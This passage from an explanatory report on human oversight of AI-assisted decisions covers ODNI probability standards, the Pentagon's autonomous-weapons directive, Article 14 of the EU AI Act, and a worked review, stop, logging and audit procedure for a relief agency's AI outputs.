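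The directive also defines words for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "unlikely" 20 to 45. The convoy's three estimates, 73, 94 and 40 percent, therefore need three different words. A report that followed the directive might read: "It is likely that loaded trucks cannot cross at 08:00. This assumes that the phone mast is working. If the mast has failed, it is unlikely that they cannot cross." A dispatcher who reads this knows to call and check whether the mast is working.

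Analysts are not allowed to combine a confidence level with a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse "high confidence", which describes the evidence, with "likely", which describes the event.

The text, as amended in 2022, doesn't mention AI. It applies to every "analytic product" but leaves open whether that includes a list of detections produced without human involvement. It also requires each agency to evaluate its products against the standards. One of the standards is that judgements be accurate, but nothing requires an agency to record whether its forecasts came true. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence agencies' joint website, the director approved the standards again in June 2023, and that version may differ from the 2022 text.

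### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that is very open to interpretation. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences against incoming attacks.

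The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that combines sensor feeds and recommends a target to a person may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that such software should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Minab strike supports the argument. The missiles hit the place people had approved, so a rule about weapons that choose their own targets would probably not have helped.

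The directive's current state is unclear. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Senator Ruben Gallego objected within a week in a letter asking Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026).

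There was no public sign of the new version by early December, but the Pentagon may have issued it quietly, as it did in April with its revised doctrine on choosing targets. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described present practice.

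When the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, KJZZ reports. The guidelines that recommend monitoring are in a memo, which has less force than a directive.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, halt them with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias.

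Making people aware of automation bias may not achieve much. In the flight-simulator experiments, teaching students about it didn't help them notice events the computer had missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's awareness requirement is hard to enforce and focuses on the provider, although the bias also comes from the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. A provider can't, for example, prevent an employer from giving each reviewer 1,000 cases a day.

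The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt. Both people know the system's answer when they check it, so they may make the same mistake.

None of this binds armies, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A relief agency's system for advising on roads is probably not on the Act's high-risk list. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the date for high-risk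 AI embedded in products as 2 August 2028.

### A working procedure

Under these rules, the relief agency still has to decide which outputs analysts should review. Suppose its system covers a whole region and produces 400 outputs a day. Two analysts have six hours each for review, and a proper check takes 15 minutes, so they can check 48. If they have to sign off all 400, they will have 108 seconds for each. It is safer to accept that 352 will go out unreviewed and to choose them carefully.

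| Output | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Routine flood map or truck count | Goes out unreviewed, with a machine-made label and the time of each observation |
| Anything that relies on an outdated record, a missing feed or sources that conflict | Waits until a person has checked that particular problem |
| Advice that is cheap to reverse, such as holding a convoy for an hour | The dispatcher reads it and decides |
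| Advice that could cost lives or is hard to reverse | A person records an answer before seeing the system's |

If more than 48 outputs a day fall into the last three rows, the agency needs more analysts or has to act on less of the system's advice.

Drivers could die if the agency picks the wrong road, so an analyst chooses between the two roads before opening the system's recommendation. If the two answers differ, the agency should look for an observation that would settle the matter, for example by calling the resident by the bridge, rather than average them. If there is no time, it follows a default that it agreed in advance. Choosing first also gives analysts regular practice without the system.

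Any driver, dispatcher or analyst can stop a convoy, but only the head of operations can restart it, after reading the reason for the stop. Stopping is easier than restarting because a needless stop usually delays the convoy by an hour, while failing to stop when necessary can get someone killed. This would be a bad rule for flood payments, where the delay itself does harm. A stop on those payments might instead expire after two hours unless a second person confirms it.

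An order to stop also has to reach the drivers. If the phone mast near the bridge is down, nobody can call them once they are close. They should wait at the last place with a signal and go on only after the dispatcher confirms the route.

**How dissent reaches the decision-maker.** An analyst who disagrees with the system writes their own estimate and the reason for it on the same page as the system's estimate: "System 73 percent. Analyst 40 percent, because the mast may be down." The decision-maker has to answer in writing. ODNI similarly requires that readers be told about significant differences between analysts. American analysts can also take a complaint about bias or poor reasoning to an ombudsman independent of their agency, though usually only after trying the agency's own procedures.

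A formal route helps little if analysts are afraid to take it. Early in 2026 the CIA retracted or revised 19 reports and described this as a correction to remove bias. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* argues that the CIA's action could instead teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable. That is one commentator's prediction, and the effect would be hard to measure because analysts who keep quiet leave no record of what they would have written.

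Doubts about a stored fact need to reach the database too. The analyst who noticed changes at the Minab school recorded them in a tool with no link to the target list. The agency should let anyone immediately mark a record as disputed, name one person who can remove the mark, and hold back every output that relies on the record until that person has done so.

**What to log.** For each output, the agency keeps:

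- the estimate, the version of the software and the observation time of every source
- the reviewer's first answer, the layers the reviewer opened and the final decision
- any stop or dissent, with the reply
- what turned out to be true, where anyone found out.

With this log, a manager can notice that someone has approved 200 recommendations after spending only eight seconds on each. Managers shouldn't penalize people for overruling the system, or people will stop doing it.

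### What an audit of the unreviewed outputs can find

The agency should check a random sample of its unreviewed outputs after they have gone out. Suppose it checks 300 and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

The agency can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size when the sample contains no errors. At a rate of 1 percent, three or four of the 352 daily outputs would still be wrong. If the sample contains one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

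The calculation assumes that the auditors catch every error they look at. If a test with planted errors shows that they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 2 percent.

A clean sample is much less reassuring when the errors are rare and serious. In the earlier sweep of 10,000 bridges, the detector flagged 45 of the 50 failed ones and left 5 among about 8,463 unflagged bridges. The chance that a random sample of 300 unflagged bridges includes at least one of the five is

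1 − (1 − 300/8,463)⁵ ≈ 0.165, or about one in six.

Five times out of six, the audit will find nothing wrong. The agency could then correctly conclude that fewer than 1 percent of the unflagged bridges have failed, but 1 percent is about 84 bridges. A clean audit therefore can't rule out that the detector found 45 failures and missed 84, which would mean it caught only 35 percent of them. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five missed failures, the agency would have to inspect about 3,800 bridges.

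The agency can do better by inspecting more of the bridges where misses are likely. Suppose 500 of the unflagged bridges are under trees or in towns, where radar works badly, and 4 of the 5 missed failures are among them. If the agency inspects 250 of those 500 and 50 of the others, its chance of finding at least one failure rises to about 94 percent. The 50 are still worth checking because the agency may be wrong about where the misses are. It also has to analyse the two groups separately, since the 300 are no longer a random sample of all the unflagged bridges.

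The second readings are another way to estimate what the system missed. In the earlier district with 1,000 roads, the system correctly marked 20 as flooded. Suppose an analyst reads the same images without seeing the system's marks and finds 15 flooded roads. The system had marked 12 of those 15, or 80 percent. If it also marked 80 percent of the flooded roads the analyst missed, its 20 are 80 percent of the total, so about 25 roads are flooded. Together they found 23, which leaves about two that both missed.

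That estimate is too low if the system and the analyst tend to miss the same roads. Neither can see water under a forest canopy, so the agency should also phone some villages there.
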